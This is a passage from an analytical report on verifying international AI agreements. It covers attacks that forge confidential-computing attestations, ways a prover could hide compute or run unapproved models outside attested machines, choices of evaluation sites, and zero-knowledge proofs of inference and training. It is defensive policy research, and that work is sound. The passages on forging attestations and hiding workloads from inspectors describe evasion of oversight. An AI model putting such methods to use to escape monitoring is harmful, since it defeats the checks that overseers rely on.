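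### When the prover owns the building

Cloud customers assume that the owner of the machine won't open it up and attack it. That assumption is usually safe, because a large cloud company has guards and cameras, and a reputation to protect. In an inspection, though, the owner may be the prover, which would then also employ the guards.

In 2025 two groups of researchers published three attacks showing that someone with physical access can cheaply defeat the protection of confidential computing. All three exploit the fact that memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so an observer can learn something from repetitions. Vendors accepted this weakness when they expanded protected memory from about 512 megabytes to as much as a terabyte.

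Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built the device for their Battering RAM attack for less than €50. They reported that someone with brief access to a server's motherboard could extract protected data without leaving a trace. WireTap, by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue, recovered the keys that sign attestations for Intel's older enclave system, SGX. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker could then "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". The tools for WireTap cost about $1,000, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*.

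These two attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. In *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the group behind WireTap extended its approach to the current type, DDR5, and to Intel TDX, which protected the main processor in the Gemini trial. The equipment, much of it second-hand, again cost less than $1,000. The researchers extracted a signing key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, and with it they could sign false reports. They also passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from a different computer while the actual workload ran unprotected.

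A fourth attack needs only software. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from the first AMD processors with SEV-SNP, AMD's current enclave system. An attacker with that secret can forge a report for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released.

| Attack | What the researchers defeated | Equipment | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Memory protection in Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Under €50 | Brief access to the motherboard |
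| WireTap | Attestation keys for Intel SGX | About $1,000 | Physical access to the server |
| TEE.fail | Attestation keys for Intel SGX and TDX, and signing keys inside an AMD SEV-SNP machine | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system |
| Shen and Qin | Root secret of first-generation AMD SEV-SNP chips | None | Control of the server's firmware |

A burglar might struggle to get all the access in the last column, but the owner of a data centre has it already.

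The vendors do not dispute the results. Intel (2025) said that the first two attacks fall outside the protection it offers and that it would not list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It pointed to an integrity feature on newer processors that can help against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel took the same position on the later attack in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail because it also treats physical attacks as out of scope (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

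According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that an update to the processor's internal code can't repair the encryption on existing chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for coping with these attacks, concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic for now.

AMD's response to the software attack is less convincing. An AMD expert saw no need for action because the attack begins with a flaw that the company had already disclosed. But AMD designed the key system so that a flaw in old firmware would not let anyone forge reports for new firmware, and Shen and Qin showed that such forgery is possible on these chips. A verifier could avoid this attack by refusing that generation of processor, but avoiding TEE.fail would mean refusing most of the servers now on sale.

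A prover under inspection could therefore take the signing key from one of its own processors and use it to certify that approved software was running when it wasn't. The verifier would receive a report with a valid signature. The risk of exposure would do little to deter the prover, because it could buy identical servers and practise in private until the attack worked every time. If it attacked the machine used in the audit above, it could also read the auditor's secret prompts.

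Moving the machine to the verifier's premises would reverse the danger. The verifier could then open the machine and steal the weights.

Baker and colleagues' objection about the cost of replacing the prover's AI chips also applies here. The 2025 attacks exploited a weakness in the main processors. There are fewer of these than AI chips, but replacing them is still the only complete repair for a flaw in the silicon.

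RAND, a research organisation, recommends confidential computing for protecting the most dangerous models. However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND's recommendation requires an enclave that withstands physical attacks. Intel and AMD do not promise this for the products that developers can buy today.

### Gaps that better encryption would not close

If a vendor fixed the memory encryption, the first remaining weakness would be anything that affects the software but is missing from the hash. For example, if an operator can turn off logging with a start-up option that the chip doesn't measure, the attestation will look the same whether logging is on or off. When the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed WhatsApp's design, it found that such gaps were a major source of vulnerabilities. Gloria Z thinks they may be the most likely way for such a system to fail. But they are ordinary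 engineering mistakes, and careful reviewers can find them.

The vendor's keys are a harder problem. Anyone who can certify a chip's key can produce a valid attestation for any software, even without a chip. Trask and colleagues say the guarantee depends on the cloud company and the chip manufacturer not colluding. That assumption is plausible when the customer is a hospital, but much less so when the customer is China and both companies are American and under pressure from Washington. The United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips. A vendor could also hide changes in the hardware.

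Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several vendors, so that each party can rely on the result from a vendor it trusts. They recognise that this makes results harder to fake but secrets easier to steal. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of subverting each of three vendors' systems. The attacker must subvert all three to fake every result, which has a 0.1% chance, but needs to subvert only one to steal the weights, which has a chance of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

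Cankaya's three clusters also hold three copies of the secrets, but an attacker who subverts one of them still has to get the data out of the room. Online enclaves don't have this second barrier.

The last gap is that attestation can't show what is running outside the attested machine. One physical server can host several virtual machines, and each enclave, by design, can't observe the others. The operator could run a forbidden model in a second virtual machine beside the attested one. It could also leave some GPUs out of the scheme.

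Gloria Z gives an example of how small this hidden share could be. A data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and the operator conceals 1% of them. The 100 hidden GPUs together perform 10^17 operations a second. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets a strict threshold for training at 10^24 operations, which they would reach in

10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

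The essay rounds this to 100 days. Chips rarely run at full speed in real training, and at 40% of full speed the same run would take about 290 days. Either way, an inspector who can account for 99% of a data centre's computing could miss a prohibited training run. The inspector would have to account for 99.9% to make the run take more than three years at full speed.

Inspectors could look for hidden work by measuring power use and network traffic. They could also require a GPU, without warning, to compute something from data the prover claims it holds in fast memory, since a GPU busy with another model would respond too slowly. Gloria Z describes these methods as promising but the overall problem as having no settled design. The methods would also bring inspectors' equipment back into the prover's data centre, removing some of the convenience that made enclaves attractive.

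### Guards, open chips and two barriers

The most direct defence against physical attacks is to guard the hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators of blockchain networks, whose enclaves can run in anyone's home, now check that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre. A stricter approach is to accept only specific processors known to be in secure locations. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines it controls, and Intel notes that attestation can already identify a platform's owner.

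All of this helps a customer who trusts the organisation guarding the machine, but it does little for a verifier if that organisation is the prover. The guards would have to answer to the verifier as well, so security would depend on who controls the building as well as on the chips.

Another reply is to make the chips open to inspection. Gloria Z considers this the most important step, and points to OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, which develop open designs for security chips. Some of this work is already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) cites recommendations from national cybersecurity agencies for open firmware and standard attestation protocols.

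Rivals could study an open design together, and might find a flaw like the one in memory encryption before the factory produced a million copies. But they would still need to know that the factory had followed the design, and to agree on who certifies the keys. Gloria Z mentions physically unclonable functions, which derive a chip's identity from tiny random differences in manufacture, as a way to keep a vendor from choosing the secret. Even with an open security chip, the much larger AI processor beside it could still be closed.

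Running enclaves inside an air-gapped hall seems to be the most useful reply in the near term. Intel and AMD assume that somebody protects their machines from physical attack, and the hall's guards would do that. The enclave would also protect against some failures by the guards. Suppose the prover releases its weights only to software it has checked, running on the verifier's machine. A bribed guard couldn't steal the weights just by copying a disk, because the disk would hold ciphertext. A thief would have to defeat the enclave while both sides' guards watched, and then get the data out of the hall.

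The air gap and the enclave are unlikely to be fully independent barriers, since an insider with time alone in the hall might break both. If the verifier had tampered with its machine before delivery, or could forge the vendor's attestations, the enclave might add no protection. But the air gap would remain, so the prover would be no worse off than in a hall without enclaves.

Confidential computing would make the verifier's work less convenient. Attestation depends on current certificates and lists of insecure firmware, which somebody would have to bring in through the one-way link. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's protected mode also disables detailed timing and profiling tools, so engineers who already can't watch their machines remotely would have even less information for working out why a replay failed.

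Confidential computing could make replay harder. In protected mode, Nvidia blocks one method of combining results across several GPUs, so the software uses another. The other method may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. A replay inside an enclave might therefore fail to match an honest original unless the prover had also used protected mode in production.

The parties could also combine the two methods by using enclaves across the prover's ordinary data centres and a small air-gapped hall for checking samples. The enclaves would sign a claim about every answer, and the hall would replay a few hundred of those answers chosen at random. A prover that forged attestations on a large scale to hide an unapproved model would fail many of the replays. Neither check would detect the 100 hidden GPUs as long as their training run sent nothing through the network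 taps, though the prover would eventually have to get the finished model out of the building or use it.

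## Host-controlled, neutral and verifier-controlled sites

The small evaluation facility for checking samples, with its three racks of isolated computers, could stand on the prover's premises, in a third country or in the verifier's capital. An air gap limits what can enter or leave the facility, but whoever controls the site can still decide who gets in, cut off the electricity and, if relations collapse, send in soldiers.

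States sometimes give up control of a building while keeping control of the land around it, as they do with foreign embassies. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, considers the same arrangement for verification sites. An embassy's own guards protect the building, but the host state can still restrict which people and equipment reach it, monitor the signals that come out and, as a last resort, take it by force. The parties therefore have to plan for the possibility that one of them will leave the agreement and keep whatever is on its territory.

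### On the prover's premises

Cankaya would put the evaluation facility inside the prover's own data centre. The prover would control the outer gate, and the prover's grid connection would be the obvious source of electricity. Cameras, sensors and perhaps a mixed team of guards would watch the racks. The verifier's inspectors would probably spend a lot of time there while the parties install and check the equipment. After that, they would return for repairs, random visits and challenges, following the pattern that Harack and colleagues describe for data centres in general.

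The main attraction is that the prover's confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. A spy who copies an encrypted model on its way to another site can keep the copy for years and decrypt it if the key leaks or someone finds a software flaw or a better method of attack. The public record for factoring RSA challenge numbers, which resemble the numbers behind RSA encryption keys, rose twice in September 2026 with the help of AI coding agents, from 829 bits to 862 and then, 16 days later, to 896, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Current systems use much stronger keys, usually of 2,048 bits or more, so these records don't threaten them directly.

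How much this matters depends on how long the secret stays valuable. The weights of a commercial model may be worth little in a few years, when better models are free to download. Military plans and private conversations in the recorded traffic could stay sensitive for decades.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and weapons sites under a treaty. Its confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2019) allows photographs, plans and other sensitive documents to stay locked up at the inspected plant if inspectors need them only there. Information that the inspected state considers confidential can leave the site only if the state consents or has received a copy. In Cankaya's facility, a fibre splitter likewise gives the prover a copy of everything that goes out.

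The OPCW's rules also cover equipment that has picked up secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Inspectors can clean it, or send it under joint seal to the OPCW for decontamination while the inspected state watches. They can also leave behind the part that holds the information or, if nothing else works, the whole device. An AI verifier should expect to lose some hardware in the same way.

### The host has all the time it wants

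The drawback of the prover's premises is that the prover is always there, while the verifier's inspectors only visit. The prover's engineers and intelligence officers can work next door for years, studying the wiring, learning the guards' habits and waiting for a camera to fail.

In May 2011 the Associated Press, citing unnamed diplomats, reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, was investigating whether Iranian officials had hacked phones and laptops that its inspectors left unattended during visits. Nobody has publicly proved the allegation, and a rack under constant surveillance is much harder to reach than an unattended phone. But the attack is plausible, and it requires only a short time alone with a device. An evaluation facility on the prover's premises would have to prevent the prover from getting that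 time at any point during the agreement, including at night.

Inspectors can make tampering riskier by removing parts without warning. Cankaya wants the splitters and other optical parts to be easy to swap, so that an inspector can take one to a laboratory immediately. A prover can allow this because these parts store no data, but it could hardly let an inspector take a server that has just processed its model weights.

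The prover also controls the cables between the facility and the outside world. It could drop a hash or an unfavourable verdict on the way to the verifier and blame a technical fault. Cankaya suggests that the network taps sign running summaries of all the hashes, so that the verifier could tell if one was missing. He leaves open whether a representative of the verifier should sit in or near the prover's data centre to receive the messages.

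A prover with many data centres would need many of these facilities. Suppose it has 50, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of letting the verifier steal something. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. A single shared facility would be safer even if its annual risk were 5%. Each facility also needs a full copy of a model's weights to replay it, and a company probably runs the same model in most of its data centres. A thief could therefore steal the full weights from whichever site is worst guarded.

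The prover has the least to fear from a political break if it hosts the site. It could expel the inspectors the same day and keep all its data. It could also seize the verifier's machines and study them for weaknesses that similar machines elsewhere might share. The verifier would keep the hashes it had collected, but it can't check a hash without the plaintext, so it could no longer check any records it hadn't yet examined. Stored records normally let the verifier wait for better screening software, but a verifier that expects a break should make its challenges early because waiting could leave it unable to check them.

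### Carrying secrets to another site

If the facility is elsewhere, the prover has to send its data there. Harack and colleagues suggest physically delivering encrypted data to an air-gapped facility and sending the decryption keys separately. The prover can also encrypt the keys so that only one particular machine in the facility can use them.

With couriers, the prover can encrypt the data with a one-time pad, which is much stronger than the encryption networks normally use. The pad is a random key as long as the data and used only once, and no future computer can decode the data without it. A terabyte of weights would need one disk for the encrypted data and another for the key, and two couriers could carry them on different days. A thief who copied only one disk would have nothing useful. Cankaya's objection to moving encrypted data is therefore weaker for couriers than for networks,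 unless the same thief can reach both couriers. The larger risk is that the plaintext still has to exist at the destination.

The OPCW has moved in the opposite direction, from couriers to networks. States must declare their chemical activities to it each year, and much of what they send is classified. The OPCW's *Secure Information Exchange (SIX)* (2014) describes the old procedure, in which states sent declarations by diplomatic pouch to their representatives, who handed them over in person. Declarations often arrived late, and states frequently blamed the logistics. Some states instead sent confidential material by ordinary post or unencrypted email, which was much less secure than the pouch or a proper electronic system.

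In 2014 the OPCW opened an online portal for encrypted files. Each state generates its own keys, keeps the private one, and sends the public one through diplomatic channels. It also chooses the highest classification level it is willing to receive through the portal. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026), 42 of the 72 annual declarations received by 21 April 2026 came through the portal. States have sent 2,588 documents this way since 2014, about 86% of them classified.

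Many states therefore accept the risk of sending encrypted secrets over a network, at least when the alternative is slow. But 30 of those 72 declarations still arrived by other means. A declaration is also much easier to give up than a model, because the state writes it for the OPCW to read and can leave out whatever the treaty doesn't ask for. A state can't leave out any of a model's weights, because the replay needs all of them.

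Once the declarations arrive, the OPCW stores them on a classified computer network. Its confidentiality policy limits access to staff with clearance and requires the organisation to supervise and record all repairs, log every time someone opens a confidential file, and audit the logs regularly. These access controls protect data less strongly than an air gap. They also depend on states trusting the OPCW's staff and computers, whereas an AI evaluation facility has to work for parties who may not trust anyone inside it.

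### One data centre on neutral ground

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both parties inspect and monitor. A third state or an international institution would control the site, which would preferably be in a country that isn't closely aligned with either party. The host would presumably supply the electricity and the outer guards. Nobody could bring anything in or take anything out unless both parties agreed.

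The full scheme proposed by Harack and colleagues uses two data centres, the prover's own and one at a neutral site. The prover runs its AI work in its own data centre, under monitoring that produces hashes or similar commitments. For a check, the prover sends encrypted records to the neutral site, where computers decrypt and check them. Both parties receive the results, and the neutral site then deletes the records in a way that the prover can verify. Harack and colleagues would use confidential computing at the neutral site, but they say the prover's data centre doesn't strictly need it.

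The prover would have long private access to the equipment on its own premises, but at a neutral site neither the prover nor the verifier can easily be alone with it. A single neutral site can also serve all of the prover's data centres, so the parties can afford to guard it heavily. They might want a few such sites in different countries, so that a second site could check a disputed result and no host country could extract concessions by threatening to close its site.

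A neutral site makes most sense when both sides have secrets to protect. A prover that submits a military model for a check against fairly ordinary rules has far more to lose than the verifier, but a verifier that brings expensive secret tests also has something to lose. In Cankaya's three-cluster design, the prover's own cluster runs the screening software, so the verifier has few secrets left to protect. The prover's premises are therefore a more natural site for this design than for one with secret tests.

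Some disputes might need human assessors inside the hall. Harack and colleagues would let them examine data that the prover had agreed to show, and each judgement would leave the building as a single bit. The signal could be as simple as a flag that both parties watch from a distance. Afterwards, the assessors might have to agree not to work for any government or major AI company for some years. Harack and colleagues also discuss making assessors live in isolation for years, but consider this unworkable in most cases.

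Isolation also complicates the parties' own surveillance. A camera that sends pictures out of an air-gapped hall could leak secrets. If the people watching the screens stay inside instead, their governments need some way to know that nobody has deceived or replaced them. Harack and colleagues raise this problem without solving it. Cankaya proposes fitting the prover's servers with sensors that can send out only an alarm. Using such sensors to monitor the hall would leak less than cameras, but would leave the parties with little evidence when an alarm went off.

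### How much trust a shared site needs

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Every party has to believe that the data centre won't leak, which Scher and Thiergart think could require new AI hardware or very strict security. In some of the futures they consider, a model's code and weights are among a government's most closely held secrets, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons. They list mutually trusted data centres among the projects that have to start early.

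Harack and colleagues sound more hopeful. They think construction of a neutral data centre could plausibly begin immediately, and that the parties might convert an existing building, although inspecting every inch of it could use up much of the saving. But they also say that the main technical barriers are security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and that having two rival states verify the site makes these problems harder. The two reports therefore disagree less than their tone suggests. Harack and colleagues consider the feasibility of such a site one of the main uncertainties about the future of AI verification.

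Some rules can be verified without replaying computations at a secure site. To show that a data centre isn't taking part in a huge training run, Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing its chips into groups of, for example, 128 and severely limiting the data that can pass between groups. Each group could still answer users' text requests, but it couldn't efficiently train a large model with the others. Inspectors could check the network equipment and leave cameras behind without seeing the code or weights. These checks can't show which model answered a user, so an agreement about approved models would still need replay and a place to do it.

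### Outsiders are interested in neutral sites too

A site that holds several countries' secrets attracts spies from all of them, and from countries that never signed the agreement. In 2018, while the OPCW was investigating the use of chemical weapons in Syria, four Russian intelligence officers flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports and parked a hired car at a hotel next to the organisation's headquarters in The Hague. ASDNews (2018), a defence trade outlet, reported that the boot contained equipment for breaking into wifi networks. According to SSPC, a think tank, the officers belonged to a military intelligence unit that had first tried to get in remotely with fraudulent emails.

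Dutch intelligence disrupted the operation, so there is no proof that the equipment would have let the officers into the OPCW's network, let alone into the part that stores classified declarations. The case does show that a state may send people across a border when remote hacking fails. An air gap would force an attacker to send people from the start.

An air-gapped hall would have no wifi to break into, but its host would still need a capable counterintelligence service, which some otherwise attractive neutral countries may lack. The hall also shouldn't be next to a public car park. At a remote site with a fence set well back from the building, stray signals would be harder to pick up and strangers would be more noticeable than in the middle of a city.

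### How much to put there

Harack and colleagues argue that a site used only for verification would give its host little diplomatic or military power, although the secrets inside could be in danger. This is plausible for a site with only a few racks, because the parties could rebuild it in another country.

They also consider a much larger version, in which states move ordinary AI training and other work to neutral data centres. The tests could then run in the same building as the work, so no data would have to leave it. The verifier would probably find a neutral data centre easier to trust than one run by the prover, and would have fewer sites to monitor. The arrangement would also discourage states from leaving the agreement, because a state that left would leave part of its computing power behind. The parties could gradually increase the share of their computing power held at these sites,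 in step with each other.

The expense of leaving is useful only if the host stays neutral. A country that held a tenth of each great power's AI chips would have a lot of leverage over both, and either power might be tempted to seize the site before the other did. Starting with a small hall for samples seems more sensible, since it would test the security and the politics while risking little beyond the samples and the models needed to check them.

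### Wiping the machines before someone takes them

The prover would worry most about soldiers arriving while its weights were in the hall, so Harack and colleagues expect that each party might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every storage device without asking the other.

A prover that had broken the rules could abuse this right by destroying the machines during a test that might expose it. It would gain little, because the hall holds only copies of the records. The verifier would still have the hashes and could demand the same records again, and a prover that couldn't produce them would fail the challenge. The parties could agree in advance that destroying the machines during a test doesn't cancel the test.

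The wipe would have to be fast. Amodo Design's memory wipe takes about 43 minutes even without the disks, which is far too slow during a raid. It would be better to keep the data encrypted whenever possible, with keys that are lost when the power goes off, and to use the slow wipe for routine clearing after each test. If the weights stayed in the hall only during tests, a surprise raid would probably find nothing, although a host that knew the timetable could raid during a test.

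### Data centres in shipping containers

Military computers raise a different problem, because a state may not want its rival to know where they are. Harack and colleagues suggest putting them in ordinary shipping containers. The two parties would inspect the hardware together and seal it inside. The prover could then move the container anywhere, while instruments inside kept sending evidence that nobody had opened it. The messages would pass through the prover's own network, which would hide where they came from. If the messages stopped for longer than an agreed time, the prover would have to bring the container back for inspection.

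These containers would hold the prover's working computers, so the parties would still need an evaluation facility to check the records. The containers separate control of the site from knowledge of its location. The prover has sole possession of the container, and the verifier relies on the initial inspection and the stream of evidence.

The evidence could reveal the container's location. A verifier might set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and see when the sensors in the container registered it. Vibrations travel through rock at roughly five kilometres a second, so a time accurate to a hundredth of a second would give the distance to within about 50 metres. Repeating this from a few different places would locate the container. Harack and colleagues suggest using shielding and less precise sensors, and keeping the raw readings from the verifier. If the sensors reported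 times only to the nearest ten seconds, the distance would be uncertain by tens of kilometres.

Repairs would also be awkward, because the container would have to go back to the joint inspection site before anyone could open it. The prover would have to install spare capacity and accept that some chips would fail. Harack and colleagues describe the whole idea as highly speculative.

An agreement that confines AI development to large data centres at known locations but allows finished models to run in hidden containers might make a political break less dangerous. If the agreement collapsed, a rival could attack the development sites but probably couldn't destroy all the containers, so it would have less to gain from striking first.

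### On the verifier's ground

A site in the verifier's own country gives the verifier the best protection against tampering, because the verifier employs the guards, supplies the electricity and can examine the building for as long as it likes. But the prover has to send its secrets to a place where its rival has these advantages.

The trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues propose could reduce this problem, because the prover's side would control the exits. On the verifier's territory, the prover would guard the cluster's outer room much as a country guards its embassy. Its guards couldn't stop an army, and they would need the verifier's permission to enter the country. Data could also leak through the power supply. Harack and colleagues cite work showing that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from an AI chip, even when it uses confidential computing. The prover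 would therefore want its own generator or a very good filter, and the verifier would have to let it bring one in.

If the prover left the agreement, it could stop sending new data but couldn't recover the data already at the site. It would have to hope that its guards had time to wipe the machines, because the verifier would keep the building and could examine whatever was left for as long as it wanted.

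When two states inspect each other, each could host the facility that checks the other's records. Each would then have something to lose if it misbehaved, much as nuclear powers deter each other by remaining vulnerable. But this works poorly against theft, because a state may never learn that its model weights have been copied and so, unlike after a bombing, may not know to retaliate.

A verifier-controlled site therefore makes sense mainly when the secrets are of modest value, or when the verifier is a domestic regulator that the company already has to obey. A great power is unlikely to accept such a site for its best models.

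### Choosing between the sites

For rivals with only a few data centres to check, the prover's premises look like the best starting point, because stolen data can't be recovered, whereas the verifier can make tampering risky by comparing several clusters, taking parts away for inspection and repeating its checks. A neutral site becomes more attractive as the number of data centres grows, or if the verifier has valuable tests to protect. The verifier's machines would handle the prover's plaintext at either site, so both would still need controls inside the room.

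| Site | Exposure to theft | Exposure to tampering | If a party leaves the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover's premises | Lowest per site, because no confidential data leaves the building, but each extra facility adds risk | Highest, because the prover can work near the equipment for years and controls the power and cables | The prover keeps its data and can seize the verifier's machines. The verifier keeps hashes that it can no longer check |
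| Neutral site | Moderate, because data has to travel and the host or an outside spy might reach it | Moderate, because both parties watch the machines but neither controls the ground | Either party can wipe the machines if it has time. The host state can seize whatever remains |
| Verifier's ground | Highest, because the verifier controls the power, the land and access to the country | Lowest, because the verifier can guard and examine everything itself | The prover can stop sending data, but the verifier keeps anything that the prover has not wiped |

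## Zero-knowledge proofs as a replacement for the facility

An evaluation facility puts the prover's plaintext inside machines that the verifier controls. Zero-knowledge proofs could make the facility unnecessary. Such a proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The prover would run the check on its own computers and send the verifier only the proof.

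Cankaya calls this plan B, and the air-gapped facility plan A. Both plans use the same network taps, hashes and random challenges, and they differ only in what happens once the verifier has picked a record. For the contract summary that the company says came from the approved Model A, a proof would work like this:

1. Both parties know the hash that the tap recorded, the commitment to Model A's weights, and the type of computation.
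2. The company keeps the traffic, the weights and all the intermediate numbers secret.
3. The company produces a proof that it knows traffic and weights matching those hashes, and that running the model on the recorded request gives the recorded answer.
4. The verifier runs a checking program on its own computer, which accepts or rejects the proof.

The company can use any hardware, because a rigged computer has practically no chance of producing a valid proof of a false statement. The verifier's tap still has to read the traffic to hash it, so some of the verifier's equipment stays in the building, but none of the verifier's programmable machines ever holds the weights.

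### Checking a multiplication without redoing it

A language model spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the prover claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has n rows and n columns. Redoing the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about n³ steps. A shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm takes about n². After the prover has fixed C, the verifier picks a random column of numbers, r, and checks whether

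A(Br) = Cr

If even one entry of C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, and the prover can't prepare for the test because it doesn't know r in advance.

Zero-knowledge proofs apply similar tests to numbers that the verifier never sees. The prover commits to the numbers, answers random questions about them, and masks its answers so that they show only whether the equations hold. For steps such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

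Some proof systems start from secret random numbers that somebody has to destroy afterwards, since anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Rival states would presumably avoid such systems. Cankaya cites a survey that identifies two families of proofs that don't need these secret numbers and should withstand quantum computers, though the proofs are larger.

### The cost of 300 checks

In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang published zkLLM, the first of these systems to handle a fairly large language model. It took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. The 300 checks that would probably expose a 1% rate of false records would take

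300 × 803 = 240,900 seconds, or about 67 hours

on that GPU. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports a rerun on a slightly different card that took about 25.5 minutes per pass, which would raise the total to more than five days.

Newer systems are much faster. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a pass over 4,096 tokens by a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which handles a model that uses about 16 billion of its 401 billion parameters on each token. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove a model's score on test questions that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. They calculated their time by adding separate measurements of the main operations, rather than by timing one complete proof.

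| System | Parameters | Tokens per check | Time per check | 300 checks on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 seconds | 67 hours |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 512 | 131 seconds | 11 hours |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | 7.7 hours |
| FlashProve | 401 billion | 1,024 | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | 46 minutes |

The systems run on different GPUs and prove different things. Sable is not zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so a verifier making 300 checks a day would have all the weights in about two months. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token, the one the model ranks highest. It doesn't check random sampling, which chat services often use to vary their answers. In zkLLMPoT, the developer sees the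 auditor's questions, so the auditor can use a secret test only once.

Even at zkLLM's speed, computing power is not the main obstacle. Cankaya considers a company with 200,000 GPUs that sets aside 100 of them, or 0.05%, to produce proofs. Those 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the company's output broke the rules. He expects a model 100 times larger to need ten times as many GPUs for the same result, assuming that the computation zkLLM requires keeps growing as slowly with model size as it has so far.

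### Rounding gets in the way

AI chips use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Chips add thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they are processing together.

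Freivalds' algorithm fails on floating-point numbers because the two sides of its equation add terms in different orders, so they can differ even when the prover is honest. Most proof systems therefore convert the model to integers, for which the order makes no difference.

The conversion need not make the model much worse. For zkLLM's 13-billion-parameter model, a standard measure of prediction error rose from 6.520 to 6.528. But the verifier wants to know whether the model produced a particular recorded answer, and an equally good model may choose different words. FlashProve's integer model and the original differ on the most likely next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, and if the differences are independent, the chance that all 100 tokens of a short answer match is 0.932^100, or less than one in a thousand, so nearly every accurate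 record of that length would fail the check.

The prover could avoid this by serving the integer model to its customers. Solberg built a server for this, which produced 213 tokens a second with 32 long requests at a time, against 366 for a standard 8-bit version of the same model on the same GPU. A company would need about 1.7 times as many GPUs for that workload, though better software could probably close part of the gap. The integer versions of two other models scored up to 1.7 percentage points lower on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Cankaya wants verification to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Changing the model for every customer would exceed that budget, although the proofs alone would easily fit within it.

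The alternative is to prove the floating-point arithmetic itself, including every rounding step. According to *ZKBoost* (2026), each addition or multiplication then becomes hundreds or thousands of constraints, the small equations that a proof must show to be true.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids much of this overhead by checking random pieces of the computation and allowing for normal rounding errors. The company's servers can run almost unchanged. But at the default settings, a company could skip almost half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would require about 6.6 times the resources per proof. So far, Song has produced this kind of proof in 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but has not yet proved that the fastest version is fully zero-knowledge.

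Song also points out that if rounding sometimes stops an honest company from producing a proof, each failure reveals something about the secret numbers that caused it. Better cryptography wouldn't fix this leak. An evaluation facility leaks information in the same way when its clusters produce different results.

### The shape of the model

Most zero-knowledge proof systems hide the weights but not the architecture, meaning how many layers the model has, how large they are and how they connect. The proof's equations follow the model's structure, so anyone who can check them can read that structure. A developer may consider the architecture almost as valuable as the weights, since it could help a rival build a similar model.

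A general checking program could solve this by taking the architecture as another secret input. Guo, Qu, Guo and Zhang have built a system that hides the architecture of convolutional networks, which mostly process images. Cankaya says it reveals only a model's approximate size. Song's design would hide a language model's architecture too, but the current version still fixes the model's rough shape.

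### Proving a training run

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to solve both problems at once for training, which is harder to prove than answering questions. Before training starts, the prover commits to its data, its initial weights and a secret description of the procedure. During training, its GPUs hash six intermediate tables in every layer at every step, while taps hash the traffic between servers.

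When the verifier later picks a step, the prover runs it again and proves that randomly chosen entries are correct and match the hashes. If 1% of the entries in a table are wrong, the chance that a check of 4,605 entries misses all the wrong ones is 0.99^4,605, or about 10^−20. The proof covers the chips' actual floating-point arithmetic, at an estimated 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. The verifier could work out the model's number of layers and approximate size, but little else.

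For a model with 405 billion parameters that costs $100 million to train, the estimated overhead is 2–10%. Most of that comes from forcing the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order. The proofs would cost about $326,000. By the same estimates, a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, whereas special chips for verification would take six to ten years.

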